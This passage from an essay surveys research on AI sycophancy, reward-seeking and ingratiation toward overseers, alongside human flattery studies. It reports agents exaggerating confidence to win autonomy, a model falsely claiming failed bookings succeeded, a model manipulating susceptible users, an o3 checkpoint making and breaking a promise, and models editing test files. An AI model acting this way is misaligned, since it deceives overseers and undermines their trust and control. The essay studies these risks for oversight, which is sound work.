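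Suppose a research manager believes a new training method cuts errors by 10%, while an agent's experiment finds only 4%. The agent's reward is higher the closer its report comes to the manager's belief. If the agent knows nothing about that belief, its own finding is its best guess at what a well-informed manager would think, so it does best to report 4%. If the manager mentioned the 10% figure when setting the task, the agent does best to report 10%. If it picked up only a vague hint, and gives the hint and the experiment equal weight, it reports 7%. The manager then takes the report as independent support for the belief, even though it partly reflects the manager's own opinion.

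The numbers are invented, but they show that the pressure to agree depends on how much the agent knows about its overseer's views. Researchers may get a more honest answer if they ask a question neutrally than if they say what they expect. But an agent that can read the team's messages and earlier drafts will often know what they expect anyway.

Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether and accept less effort in return for honesty. The urge to conform also leads firms to centralise decisions more than they otherwise would. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) examined the related problem of supervisors who favour some workers over others. They concluded that firms will make pay less sensitive to performance and allocate rewards by bureaucratic procedures, even though these procedures are known to be inefficient after the fact.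 Firms may also tie wages to jobs. Monitoring supervisors directly has its own dangers, including creating more yes men.

An AI company could likewise tie an agent's access to a fixed list of tests and roles, so that a manager's enthusiasm mattered less. This would sometimes deny access to an agent that deserved it. The agent would also have much less to gain by winning the manager over, but more by doing well on the tests.

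Prendergast's yes-man argument applies more easily to AI training than Sobel's, because it does not require the model to be secretly hostile or to have a long-term plan. Reward takes the place of pay, so graders who favour reports they agree with will get more such reports. The model might produce them by reasoning about what its grader believes, or out of a learned habit of following hints in the question. The argument applies in both cases, so it supports selected pleasing at least as well as reward-seeking.

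Prendergast's remedy of abolishing bonuses carries over less easily to AI systems, because reinforcement learning cannot work without a reward, whereas a firm without bonuses still has salaried employees with skills and consciences. The nearest equivalent is to reward only answers that someone can check against the facts.

### When stated confidence earns autonomy

One way to do this is to ask an agent how confident it is before it acts, then compare its answer with what happens. If an agent says it is 92% confident in each of many code changes, about 92% of them should turn out to be correct. Presenting oneself as able, which is one of Jones's tactics, would then become a claim that the company could test.

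Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, proved that the method runs into trouble if the company also uses the agent's stated confidence to decide whether it may act alone. They write the agent's payoff as

V = w_C S(r, p) + w_A q(r) R

- p is the true probability that the action will succeed, which the agent knows and the supervisor does not.
- r is the probability that the agent reports.
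- S(r, p) is a score for accuracy. It comes from a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which honest reporting, r = p, gives the best expected score.
- q(r) is the probability that the supervisor approves the action after seeing the report.
- R is the reward for the task, which the agent gets only with approval.
- w_C and w_A are the weights on accuracy and on acting autonomously.

If w_A were zero, honesty would be the best policy. The second term gives the agent a reason to exaggerate, and simple assumptions show by how much. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, penalises the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Apart from a term that the report cannot affect, its expected value is −(r − p)². Let R be 1, and let the probability of approval equal the reported confidence, so that q(r) = r. The payoff becomes

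V = −w_C (r − p)² + w_A r

Its slope as r changes is −2w_C (r − p) + w_A, which is zero at the best report:

r = p + w_A / (2w_C)

With a true probability of 0.6, w_C = 1 and w_A = 0.2, the agent reports 0.7. It loses 0.01 in accuracy and gains 0.02 from the better chance of approval. Some exaggeration benefits the agent however small w_A is, because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration while the benefit grows in proportion to it. The formula does not apply when it would give a report above 1.

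A supervisor who knew the weights could subtract 0.1 from every report. But this approval rule also turns down some excellent proposals and lets through some bad ones, so most supervisors would prefer a threshold. Suppose the company approves any action with a reported confidence of at least 0.9. An agent with a true probability of 0.6 gets no approval if it is honest. If it reports 0.9, it loses w_C × (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09w_C, and gains w_A. The agent therefore does better by exaggerating when w_A exceeds 0.09w_C.

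With the same weights as before, the agent would now report 0.9 for every action whose true probability of success lay between about 0.45 and 0.9. The supervisor can no longer correct the reports by subtraction, because an action with a probability near 0.45 gets the same report as one with a probability near 0.9.

Lovén and colleagues show that if the accuracy penalty is heavy enough, a supervisor can raise the approval threshold until only agents with a good enough chance of success benefit from exaggerating to reach it. For example, if the accuracy penalty has weight w_C = 1 and autonomy has weight w_A = 0.04, a supervisor who wants actions with at least a 70% chance of success should require a stated confidence of 90%. The supervisor then approves the right actions, although many of the reports behind them are false. This requires the supervisor to know the weights, and if the agent values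 autonomy too highly, even a threshold of 100% will let some bad proposals through.

The trilemma of the title follows from this. An agent cannot combine choosing the most useful action, reporting its confidence accurately and always acting without human approval if some of the most useful actions fall short of the supervisor's standard. Under a sharp threshold, it can do any two of these. It can ask permission when unsure, choose safer but less useful actions, or exaggerate its confidence. Lovén and colleagues call an agent that exaggerates the "autonomous sycophant", although it doesn't flatter anyone and only reports more confidence than the facts support.

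The proof counts a report as accurate only if it matches the chance of success for that particular action. Ordinary audits apply a weaker standard, checking only whether, say, 92% of the actions reported at 92% succeed. Suppose half an agent's actions have a 99% chance of success and half have an 85% chance. By reporting 92% for all of them, the agent would pass the audit and clear a 90% threshold every time, even though half its actions fall below that threshold.

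### How hard exaggeration is to detect

Even where an audit would reveal exaggeration, it may need a lot of data. Each action either succeeds or fails, so the success rate over a small number of actions varies a good deal by luck. This variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of actions. To detect a gap of size Δ between reported confidence and actual success, the variation has to be smaller than Δ, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² actions. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number needed. By the bound in the proof, about 600 actions are enough to detect a gap of 0.1, and about 2,400 to detect a gap of 0.05, with the chances of a false alarm and of a miss each below 5%.

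Exaggeration is easier to detect if the agent reports complete certainty, because a single failure then disproves the claim. A cautious agent that exaggerates would avoid such reports. The calculation also assumes that the company can tell whether each action succeeded.

### An experiment with 540 configurations

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model. They gave it 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming, and generated up to 32 answers to each. They measured confidence by the average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. A selection program then chose the answer with the highest payoff, counting both accuracy and a bonus for confidence above the approval threshold. The 540 configurations came from combining six numbers of candidate answers, six weights on approval, three thresholds and five random seeds.

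Without the approval bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the average squared error of the confidence reports. With the largest bonus, the error was 41% higher than without it. On tasks where the model was usually too unreliable to deserve approval, 66% of the chosen answers had a confidence at or just above the threshold of 0.7, compared with 19% without selection. Choosing answers at random removed this bunching. All five main predictions held, and held again with two other small models, Gemma 2 and Yi.

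The language model produced varied answers, and the researchers' program, which knew which answers were correct, picked the ones that scored best under a formula containing the bonus. The program, not the model, was selecting for approval. The experiment confirms that such selection distorts confidence as the mathematics predicts, and that the answers of real language models vary enough for this to happen. It does not show that a model would learn to exaggerate in training, a question Lovén and colleagues leave to future work.

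When approval depends on a sharp threshold, exaggerating slightly usually makes a report less accurate without winning approval. Training that starts from honest reports and changes them in small steps may therefore never discover the larger lie that would be rewarded. Training that tries more varied reports is more likely to find it. With smoother approval rules, even small exaggerations bring a benefit, so training encourages exaggeration from the start.

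The incentive could arise easily. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, and it cannot finish a task without approval, then w_A is above zero whether or not the agent wants freedom. Lovén and colleagues intend the payoff to describe the pressures on training, and do not suppose that a language model secretly knows p and decides to misreport it. Common methods of training on human preferences have no separate score for accurate confidence. If graders like confident answers, those methods do nothing to discourage exaggeration. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers asked the model to state its confidence in words. It claimed complete certainty in 93% of the selected answers and 95% certainty in the rest, however hard the question was.

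### Taking the decision away from the agent

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which give up some autonomy to preserve usefulness and accurate reports. In the first, commitment, the company fixes a list of tasks the agent may do alone and a rule for handing the others to a competent person or a more capable system. It does this before the agent reports anything, so the agent cannot use its reports to gain tasks that are not on the list. They assume that something enforces the rule, since the payoff alone would still tempt the agent to break it. They also assume that whoever takes over does the work well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reaches them, the arrangement loses much of its value.

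The second remedy separates the roles. One system chooses the action, and another, called a critic, reports how likely it is to succeed. The developers train the critic only for accuracy, so it gains nothing from an action being approved and does best by reporting honestly. Actions whose reported chance of success is below the threshold do not go ahead, and the company loses whatever they would have achieved.

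The critic has to know as much about the action as the system proposing it, and small errors matter more than its accuracy score suggests. A critic that is typically wrong by 0.1 loses only about 0.01 on the Brier score, but the share of substandard actions it lets through grows in proportion to the 0.1. A company would also have to keep the critic's motives separate in practice. If it chose its next critic because teams preferred one that approved their agents' work, it would be rewarding approval again.

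## Training experiments on whether models learn to please their graders

Lovén and colleagues left open whether a model would learn to seek approval through its own training. The first evidence came from chatbots trained on human ratings. Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that language models tend to confirm what users already believe, and gave some evidence that training on people's preferences contributes to this. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that, after training on human feedback, models could mislead their evaluators into approving wrong answers to factual and programming questions, which is more troubling for oversight.

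*Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when it is trained only for users' approval. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, talk to users simulated by other language models, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained the model on the best and worst conversations, then repeated the cycle. In one setting, the user wanted to book a restaurant or a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather.

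Even when no more than 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful answers, the model learned to recognise those users from subtle cues, manipulate them, and behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the originals. Mixing safety examples into the training improved scores on safety tests but did little to change the manipulative behaviour. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

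Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and simulated users may reward things that most real people would not. But engineers differ in how easily praise wins them over. A model that learned from their ratings might flatter only the susceptible ones, so the sceptics on the team would see nothing wrong. To do this, the model would need some way to tell team members apart and far more ratings than one team normally gives. The experiment drew on about 128,000 opening situations.

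### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can pick up a habit of agreeing without any notion of who is scoring it. Researchers can test whether a model takes its grader into account by changing what it believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

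Watching a model in ordinary use would not show whether it has learned to please its graders, because a model that follows its developers' wishes and one that seeks reward can behave alike. The model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. Telling the model in its instructions what the grader wants could trigger evaluation awareness, since a capable model may suspect that it is being tested.

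The researchers therefore used training to instil the beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers describing a world in which some claim was true, for example that OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher scores to programs with double quotation marks. Further training on these documents leads a model to treat the claim as fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on that information, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

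Even then, a model that switched to double quotation marks might simply have inferred that users like them too. Something similar happened in early trials. A model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The team's solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader wants style A and users want style B, while another copy learned the reverse. Each trained on about 9,200 documents, with equal amounts of text about the two authorities. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

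gap = R(grader wants A, users want B) − R(grader wants B, users want A)

R is the share of programs in which the model uses style A. The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows users, and 0 for one that ignores both. For most comparisons, the researchers converted each share to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting. Otherwise, a style that the model already used nearly all the time would have little room to change.

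The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks and two ways of building a list. Besides the grader and users, the authorities included OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader, as the original model had, although the training had moved it towards users. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change between two versions of a model than at measuring a single version.

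### Broken promises

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to make its o3 model more capable. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that the public used.

On the matters of taste, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against the leadership, so they had not simply become more responsive to every authority in the documents. The trend was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on a set of longer exercises. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

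The team then tested the model on a task where finishing the work conflicts with honesty. The model needs a certain tool to finish, but to get permission to use it, the model must promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. In log-odds, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.75 at the early checkpoint to about 4.2 at the late one. A second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

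The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior. An evaluator who tested only the copy that had learned this would see a model that kept its promise 91% of the time, and could not tell that this depended on a belief about scoring.

In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any lie as a serious failure, but reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code and that an honest refusal would fail them. It decided to make the promise and break it, which it called "explicit deception".

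Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each without the other. A well-known program that learned to spin a boat in circles was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of reward and so was not seeking it. A model that considers cheating on a test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward while behaving as its designers intended.

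Reward hacking may nevertheless teach a model to seek reward more generally. Redwood Research gave the team two models that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On one of the style choices, this training had raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them. Redwood's staff also had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply.

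### Doubts about the trend

Later checkpoints might side with the grader more often just because they make more use of the documents. On ten of the task sets, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers that recalled the authorities' preferences correctly. The grader's advantage still grew, but on those ten sets the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so this check rests on little data. More reassuringly, the trend also appeared when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length, and when they used plain percentages instead of log-odds.

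The evidence for a trend also comes from a single training run, and *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, could not reproduce the trend on another model. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. Still, this null result and the small effect in Kimi K2.5 together suggest that reward-seeking varies a good deal between models.

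Anthropic reports cited by Højmark and colleagues describe related signs in more recent models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, when researchers pushed internal activity away from the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests the model was using its representation of the grader, though it may have done so to understand the task.

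### Approval as an end or a means

Suppose one model wants its grader's approval for its own sake, and another wants it only as protection from retraining. Both will use double quotation marks if they learn that the grader likes them, and avoid them if they learn that the grader dislikes them. The test measures the gap between these two conditions, which is the same for both models, so it doesn't distinguish their motives.

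Højmark and colleagues call a model's motive terminal if it wants the grader's approval for its own sake, and instrumental if it wants the approval for what it leads to. Their definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both. Their documents changed what the grader wanted but not what its approval would lead to, so both motives always favored the same actions. The broken promises are therefore as consistent with a tendency to please that training selected for as with strategic ingratiation. They are evidence against a fixed habit, because a habit would not change with the model's beliefs about the grader.

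If a grader's scores no longer had any consequences, a model that wanted approval for its own sake should keep trying to please the grader, while a model that used approval as protection would have no reason to. A follow-up experiment could teach one copy of a model that scores decide whether developers retrain it, and another that nobody uses the scores. If only the first copy tried to please the grader, it would probably be treating approval as a means to another goal. But the experiment would not reveal what that goal was, and a more capable model might notice that someone had implanted its belief about the scores.

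### How pleasing traits spread

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards helps under almost any scoring rule. A trick that solves one kind of task is reinforced only when that task comes up. If training covers a hundred kinds of tasks equally, each trick can be reinforced on about 1% of them, while the habit of asking what the grader will check can be reinforced on all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a toy mathematical model, in which sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

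Researchers are beginning to supplement such arguments with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait instead of its symptoms.

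Traits can also spread without any grader rewarding them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how selection changes the average of a trait. In the simplest case, where each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the formula is:

change in trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait get higher rewards on average. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the hunch of the engineer who asked, and the grader checks only whether an answer is correct. The engineers know their field, so 60% of the agreeing answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others. The average reward is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Agreement therefore rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60% of answers,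 although the grader never rewarded agreement itself.

The numbers in the example are invented, but *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* showed a trait rising in the same way in a toy training run when it accompanied good answers, and falling when it accompanied bad ones. Rewarding only checkable answers would therefore not always prevent agreement from spreading. Developers could remove agreement's advantage in the example by including enough questions on which the engineers' hunches are wrong.

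Training a model to sound friendlier can also make it more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on conversations with answers that sounded warmer but were meant to convey the same content. They hypothesised that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns the style may learn the avoidance too. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average across questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The difference grew to 11 points when users stated a mistaken belief and 11.9 when they expressed sadness, but shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration or deference towards the model.

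After the training, the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model's score on one test. When the researchers trained three of them on cold, terse answers instead, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The models learned from examples in this experiment, and no grader rewarded agreement. An AI company could therefore make its internal assistant more sycophantic just by giving it a pleasant personality, and the company's usual tests of ability might not reveal the change. The result may not apply to such an assistant, however, because the models dated from 2024 and engineers can check code by running it, but can't check a medical answer that way.

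Released models also respond to a user's mood. Li and colleagues extended their comparison of third-person and direct judgments by telling seven models that the user had lately been feeling angry, sad, lonely, distressed or happy in one of three ways. Loneliness had the largest effect, raising the share of criticisms that the models withheld by 12.9 points on average, but even joy raised it by 7.8 points.

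When posts stated an unpopular opinion, the models rarely switched from disagreeing to agreeing, and more often took no position. When the prompt indicated that the user was angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into non-committal replies rose by 63 percentage points. Li and colleagues did not study how training produced these responses, and they tested Reddit posts rather than research plans. But an engineer who mentions a terrible week before asking for a review of a plan might get a reply that sounds thoughtful and leaves out the plan's flaw.

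### Are models merely complacent?

Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that none of this should be called sycophancy, because a sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage, and a language model has no interests and no idea of advantage. They prefer "complacency", a tendency to leave the user's claims unquestioned because training data, rewards and product design all favour agreement. On this view, only developers can be sycophants, and the remedy is to change what developers reward. If they are right, training can select for pleasing behaviour in language models, but the models cannot ingratiate themselves strategically.

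Complacency describes some of the evidence well. The warm models did not correct mistaken beliefs, and the models that Li and colleagues tested often avoided an argument by giving no opinion. Complacency fits the simulated bookings much less well, because the model itself introduced the false claim that the booking had succeeded; no user had suggested it. In other settings, the model also learned to manipulate some users while treating the rest properly.

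The o3 checkpoints are even harder to describe as complacent, because a model that passively went along with the person in front of it would not promise a supervisor one thing and then do the opposite. The two copies of the late checkpoint had the same supervisor and the same task. They differed in what they believed about a grader who took no part in the conversation and whose wishes conflicted with those of the model's developers.

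Germani and Spitale could reply that this is still statistical patterning, with no desire behind it, and the experiments do not refute that. But *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* shows how researchers can describe a system's motivations without assuming that it has desires. It treats a motivation as a description that helps predict what a system will do, and makes no claim about the mechanism inside. In that sense a model can seek reward whether or not it wants anything, and its lack of desires would do little to protect a company that had relaxed its oversight.

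The difference between the two descriptions matters most when developers try to fix the problem. Germani and Spitale suggest rewarding correction and penalising uncritical agreement. That should help if a model is only complacent, but a reward-seeking model might instead learn that this particular grader dislikes agreement, and object only where it expects to be graded. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training against misconduct carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Germani and Spitale's advice to examine what developers reward is sound either way.

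### Pleasing a grader and pleasing a colleague

The grader in the o3 experiment was a program that scores code, so it had no feelings to appeal to and no authority to widen an agent's access. Scoring well meant breaking a promise to a supervisor and disregarding the company's leadership. This is almost the reverse of ingratiation towards staff, and a supervisor who discovered the broken promise would presumably trust the model less.

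Reward-seeking would lead a model to ingratiate itself with staff only if it treated them as graders. That could happen when engineers rate an agent's work and the company trains on their ratings, or when a safety team scores the agent's behaviour before release. Højmark and colleagues define graders broadly enough to include monitors in deployment, but they did not test whether a model adapts to the person who decides its permissions. They showed that a model can learn to favour OpenAI's leadership when researchers train it to. In the o3 run, the model instead favoured the grader more, relative to the leadership, as training went on.

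The models in Wen and colleagues' study misled human raters, who are closer to the overseers who matter because their judgments shape the model. But raters seldom work with the model as a colleague, and they do not give it passwords. The results on automated graders apply most directly where a company uses one model to approve another's actions or to judge whether it is safe to release. In those cases the overseer is itself a grader, so a model could gain access by satisfying it, without winning over any staff.

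## Studies of flattery and favours among people

Whether a pleasing model could also win over the staff depends on how people respond to someone who sets out to please them. Psychologists have studied this for decades, in laboratories and workplaces. The largest body of results comes from the studies Gordon pooled. *Political Skills which Increase Income* (Xodarap, 2014), a guide to this research on the forum LessWrong, gives their number as 69 and lists the average effect of each tactic. The effects are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

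| What the person did | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Flattered the target | 0.31 |
| Agreed with the target's opinions | 0.23 |
| Presented themselves well, by any method | 0.15 |
| Presented themselves modestly | 0.77 |
| Apologised for poor performance | 0.59 |
| Promoted themselves | −0.17 |
| Did favours | 0.05 |

An effect of 0.31 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen flatterer will score higher than a randomly chosen non-flatterer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. The large figures for modesty and apology are less certain because they come from only part of the self-presentation studies. But language models often apologise, and an agent that admits a failed run and plays down its ability may win more goodwill than one that boasts about its tests. Favours had almost no effect, so the agent that tidied files without being asked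 may have gained little.

Flattery was the most effective tactic whatever the target's rank, and its lead was greatest when the target was a superior. It worked less well when the target saw through it, though Xodarap notes that even obvious flattery usually had some effect. The effects were much larger in laboratories than in workplaces, where the average was negative. One commenter suggested that ingratiation may work only at first, before colleagues get to know each other. Xodarap replied that the setting made no difference once Gordon's analysis accounted for transparency, so workplace attempts may have failed because they were more obvious. Alternatively, weak employees may flatter more, as Jones's work would predict, which would lower the average even if flattery helped each of them a little.

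*Influence Tactics and Work Outcomes* (Higgins, Judge and Ferris, 2003) pooled 23 studies of how employees' tactics relate to their success. Xodarap reports correlations of 0.23 for ingratiation and 0.26 for making a logical case with data. The other four tactics, including self-promotion and assertiveness, had correlations close to zero. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. It also does not show that ingratiation caused success, because employees whose bosses treat them well may be nicer to their bosses as a result.

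Wayne and Liden (1995), in *Effects of Impression Management on Performance Ratings*, reduced this problem by measuring behaviour before ratings. Six weeks after supervisors and subordinates began working together, the researchers recorded how the subordinates presented themselves, how much the supervisors liked them and how similar the supervisors felt to them. They collected performance ratings after six months. The results fitted a model in which the subordinates' behaviour raised their ratings by making supervisors like them more and feel more similar to them, though good workers might still have been more pleasant from the start.

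*Ingratiation and popularity as antecedents of justice* (Koopman, Matta and colleagues, 2015) reports two field studies and an experiment in which participants said how they would treat an employee who did or did not ingratiate himself. Across the three studies, ingratiation generally led to a better relationship with the supervisor, and so to fairer treatment, such as more respect and more truthful explanations. Ingratiation did not improve the relationship for popular employees, which suggests that an AI agent whose good work has already made it popular might gain little from flattery. The researchers measured fairness but not how closely supervisors checked employees' work.

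How well ingratiation works also depends on skill. *Should you kiss ass if you're not good at it?* (2010) quotes a study of 173 pairs of supervisors and subordinates in a state agency. Among employees who made heavy use of ingratiation or similar tactics, the politically skilled got better ratings than the unskilled. Among those who used the tactics little, the unskilled got better ratings. People easily see through clumsy flattery, but a model that has learned from millions of conversations is unlikely to remain bad at it.

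### Targets and onlookers

*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) gives several reasons why people believe flattery directed at them. The praise usually matches their own favourable opinion of themselves, so they seldom examine the motive behind it. They also find it hard to dislike someone who thinks well of them, and may feel that they owe something in return.

Scientific American describes an experiment that tested the first of these reasons, that people accept flattery because they want to think well of themselves. Some participants wrote about a part of their personality they would like to change, and others about a trait they valued. As one would expect if this reason is right, insincere flattery had more effect on the gut reactions of the first group than on those of the second. An engineer whose experiment has just failed may therefore be easier to flatter than one whose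 experiment has just succeeded. This could be a problem because Li and colleagues found that models withhold more criticism from users who say they feel low.

Knowing that flattery is insincere gives only partial protection against it. *Does insincere flattery actually work?* (2010) quotes research on compliments from marketing agents with an obvious ulterior motive. People discounted the compliments when they thought about them, but their favourable first reaction persisted alongside the more sceptical judgment and had more influence on what followed. In *Sincere praise and flattery*, participants received praise from faces on a screen. They rated flattery as less reliable than sincere praise, yet preferred the flattering face to the control face. Staff at an AI company know that language models flatter people, and these results suggest that this knowledge would weaken the effect without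 removing it.

Onlookers don't get the pleasure of being flattered, and they can see that the flatterer depends on the target. Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* gives this dependence as the reason observers so easily recognise flattery of a superior. *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) reported five experiments on such flattery. Participants judged a person who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates to be extremely dislikeable and "slimy". They suspected an ulterior motive from the pleasantness towards superiors alone, and the unpleasantness towards subordinates confirmed their suspicion. They noticed the pattern without prompting, however much time they had, and sometimes saw it where it did not exist.

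A model that is pleasant to everyone does not show onlookers this contrast. It also looks less dependent than a junior employee, because it draws no salary and needs no promotion, so both cues that make human bystanders suspicious may be missing. The model that Williams and colleagues trained did treat susceptible users differently from the rest, but an observer would have had to compare conversations to notice.

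Onlookers are not always better judges, either. A summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST (2016), describes four experiments in which shoppers saw a salesperson flatter another customer. The researchers argued that even sincere flattery annoys observers because it makes them envious, and that this gut reaction persists even after they judge the flatterer sincere. Onlookers' suspicion of a flatterer may therefore come partly from resentment rather than insight. If an AI system compliments everybody, an engineer is unlikely to envy a colleague it has complimented, so this source of suspicion may be weaker too.

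Onlookers also take cues from the person being flattered. In an experiment that Fortune (2016) describes, people playing newcomers to a job watched an employee flatter a supervisor. When the supervisor responded warmly, calling the employee a "good guy", the newcomers felt positively about the supervisor, and the flattery had almost no influence on their impressions. Someone who joins a team whose respected leader is fond of its AI agent may similarly accept that relationship.

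### Whether colleagues object

The fifth link is the company's failure to notice in time, and a sceptical colleague can break it only by acting on the problem. Rogers and colleagues asked 105 professionals in Singapore what they had seen at work. Sixty-nine percent had watched a coworker flatter their leader. Of those who had, 39% had seen the leader grant the flatterer a favour, and 39% thought the leader did not realise that the flatterer wanted one. The favours included help with promotions, pay rises and bonuses.

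In one experiment, 164 people prepared a short presentation and competed for a $10 bonus. Each read a transcript in which a supposed rival flattered the experimenter ("You must be really smart!") and asked for tips. Participants who read that the experimenter gave the tips rated the experimenter's naivety at 2.69 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.89 among those who read that the experimenter refused. They also rated the laboratory as less fair (4.10 compared with 5.17) and were less willing to take part in another study with the same experimenter. They did not rate the experimenter as less competent.

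Both versions of the transcript contained the flattery, so the experiment isolates the effect of granting the favour. Participants had also just seen a rival get help in a contest for money. An engineer loses nothing comparable when a manager gives an AI agent wider access, and so has less reason to object. Thinking less of a leader is also not the same as correcting one. The participants' main option was to stay away next time. At a company, people who lose faith in a manager's judgment might leave the team, and those who agree with the manager would remain.

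### Boardrooms

Using survey data from Forbes 500 companies, Westphal and Stern (2006) found evidence that managers seeking seats on company boards could make up for a lack of elite credentials with flattery and similar tactics. Directors supervise a company's top managers, so in these cases ingratiation helped people become overseers themselves.

In surveys by Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), chief executives who got more flattery and agreement from other managers tended to be more confident in their own strategic judgment and were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. If the same happened to the head of an AI research team, a model could do harm without getting any new permissions, because its agreement would help make the manager trust the existing safety plan too much.

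Neither study could assign flattery at random. People who are good at flattery may also be good at the rest of a director's job, and confident executives may attract or encourage flatterers. The studies are better evidence that experienced senior people remain open to flattery than of how much it changes their decisions.

### Doctors and free meals

*Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) examined drug companies' favours to doctors. The researchers combined US federal records of the companies' payments with the prescriptions that 279,669 doctors wrote for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. They looked at four promoted drugs, each the most prescribed brand in its class. Ninety-five percent of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

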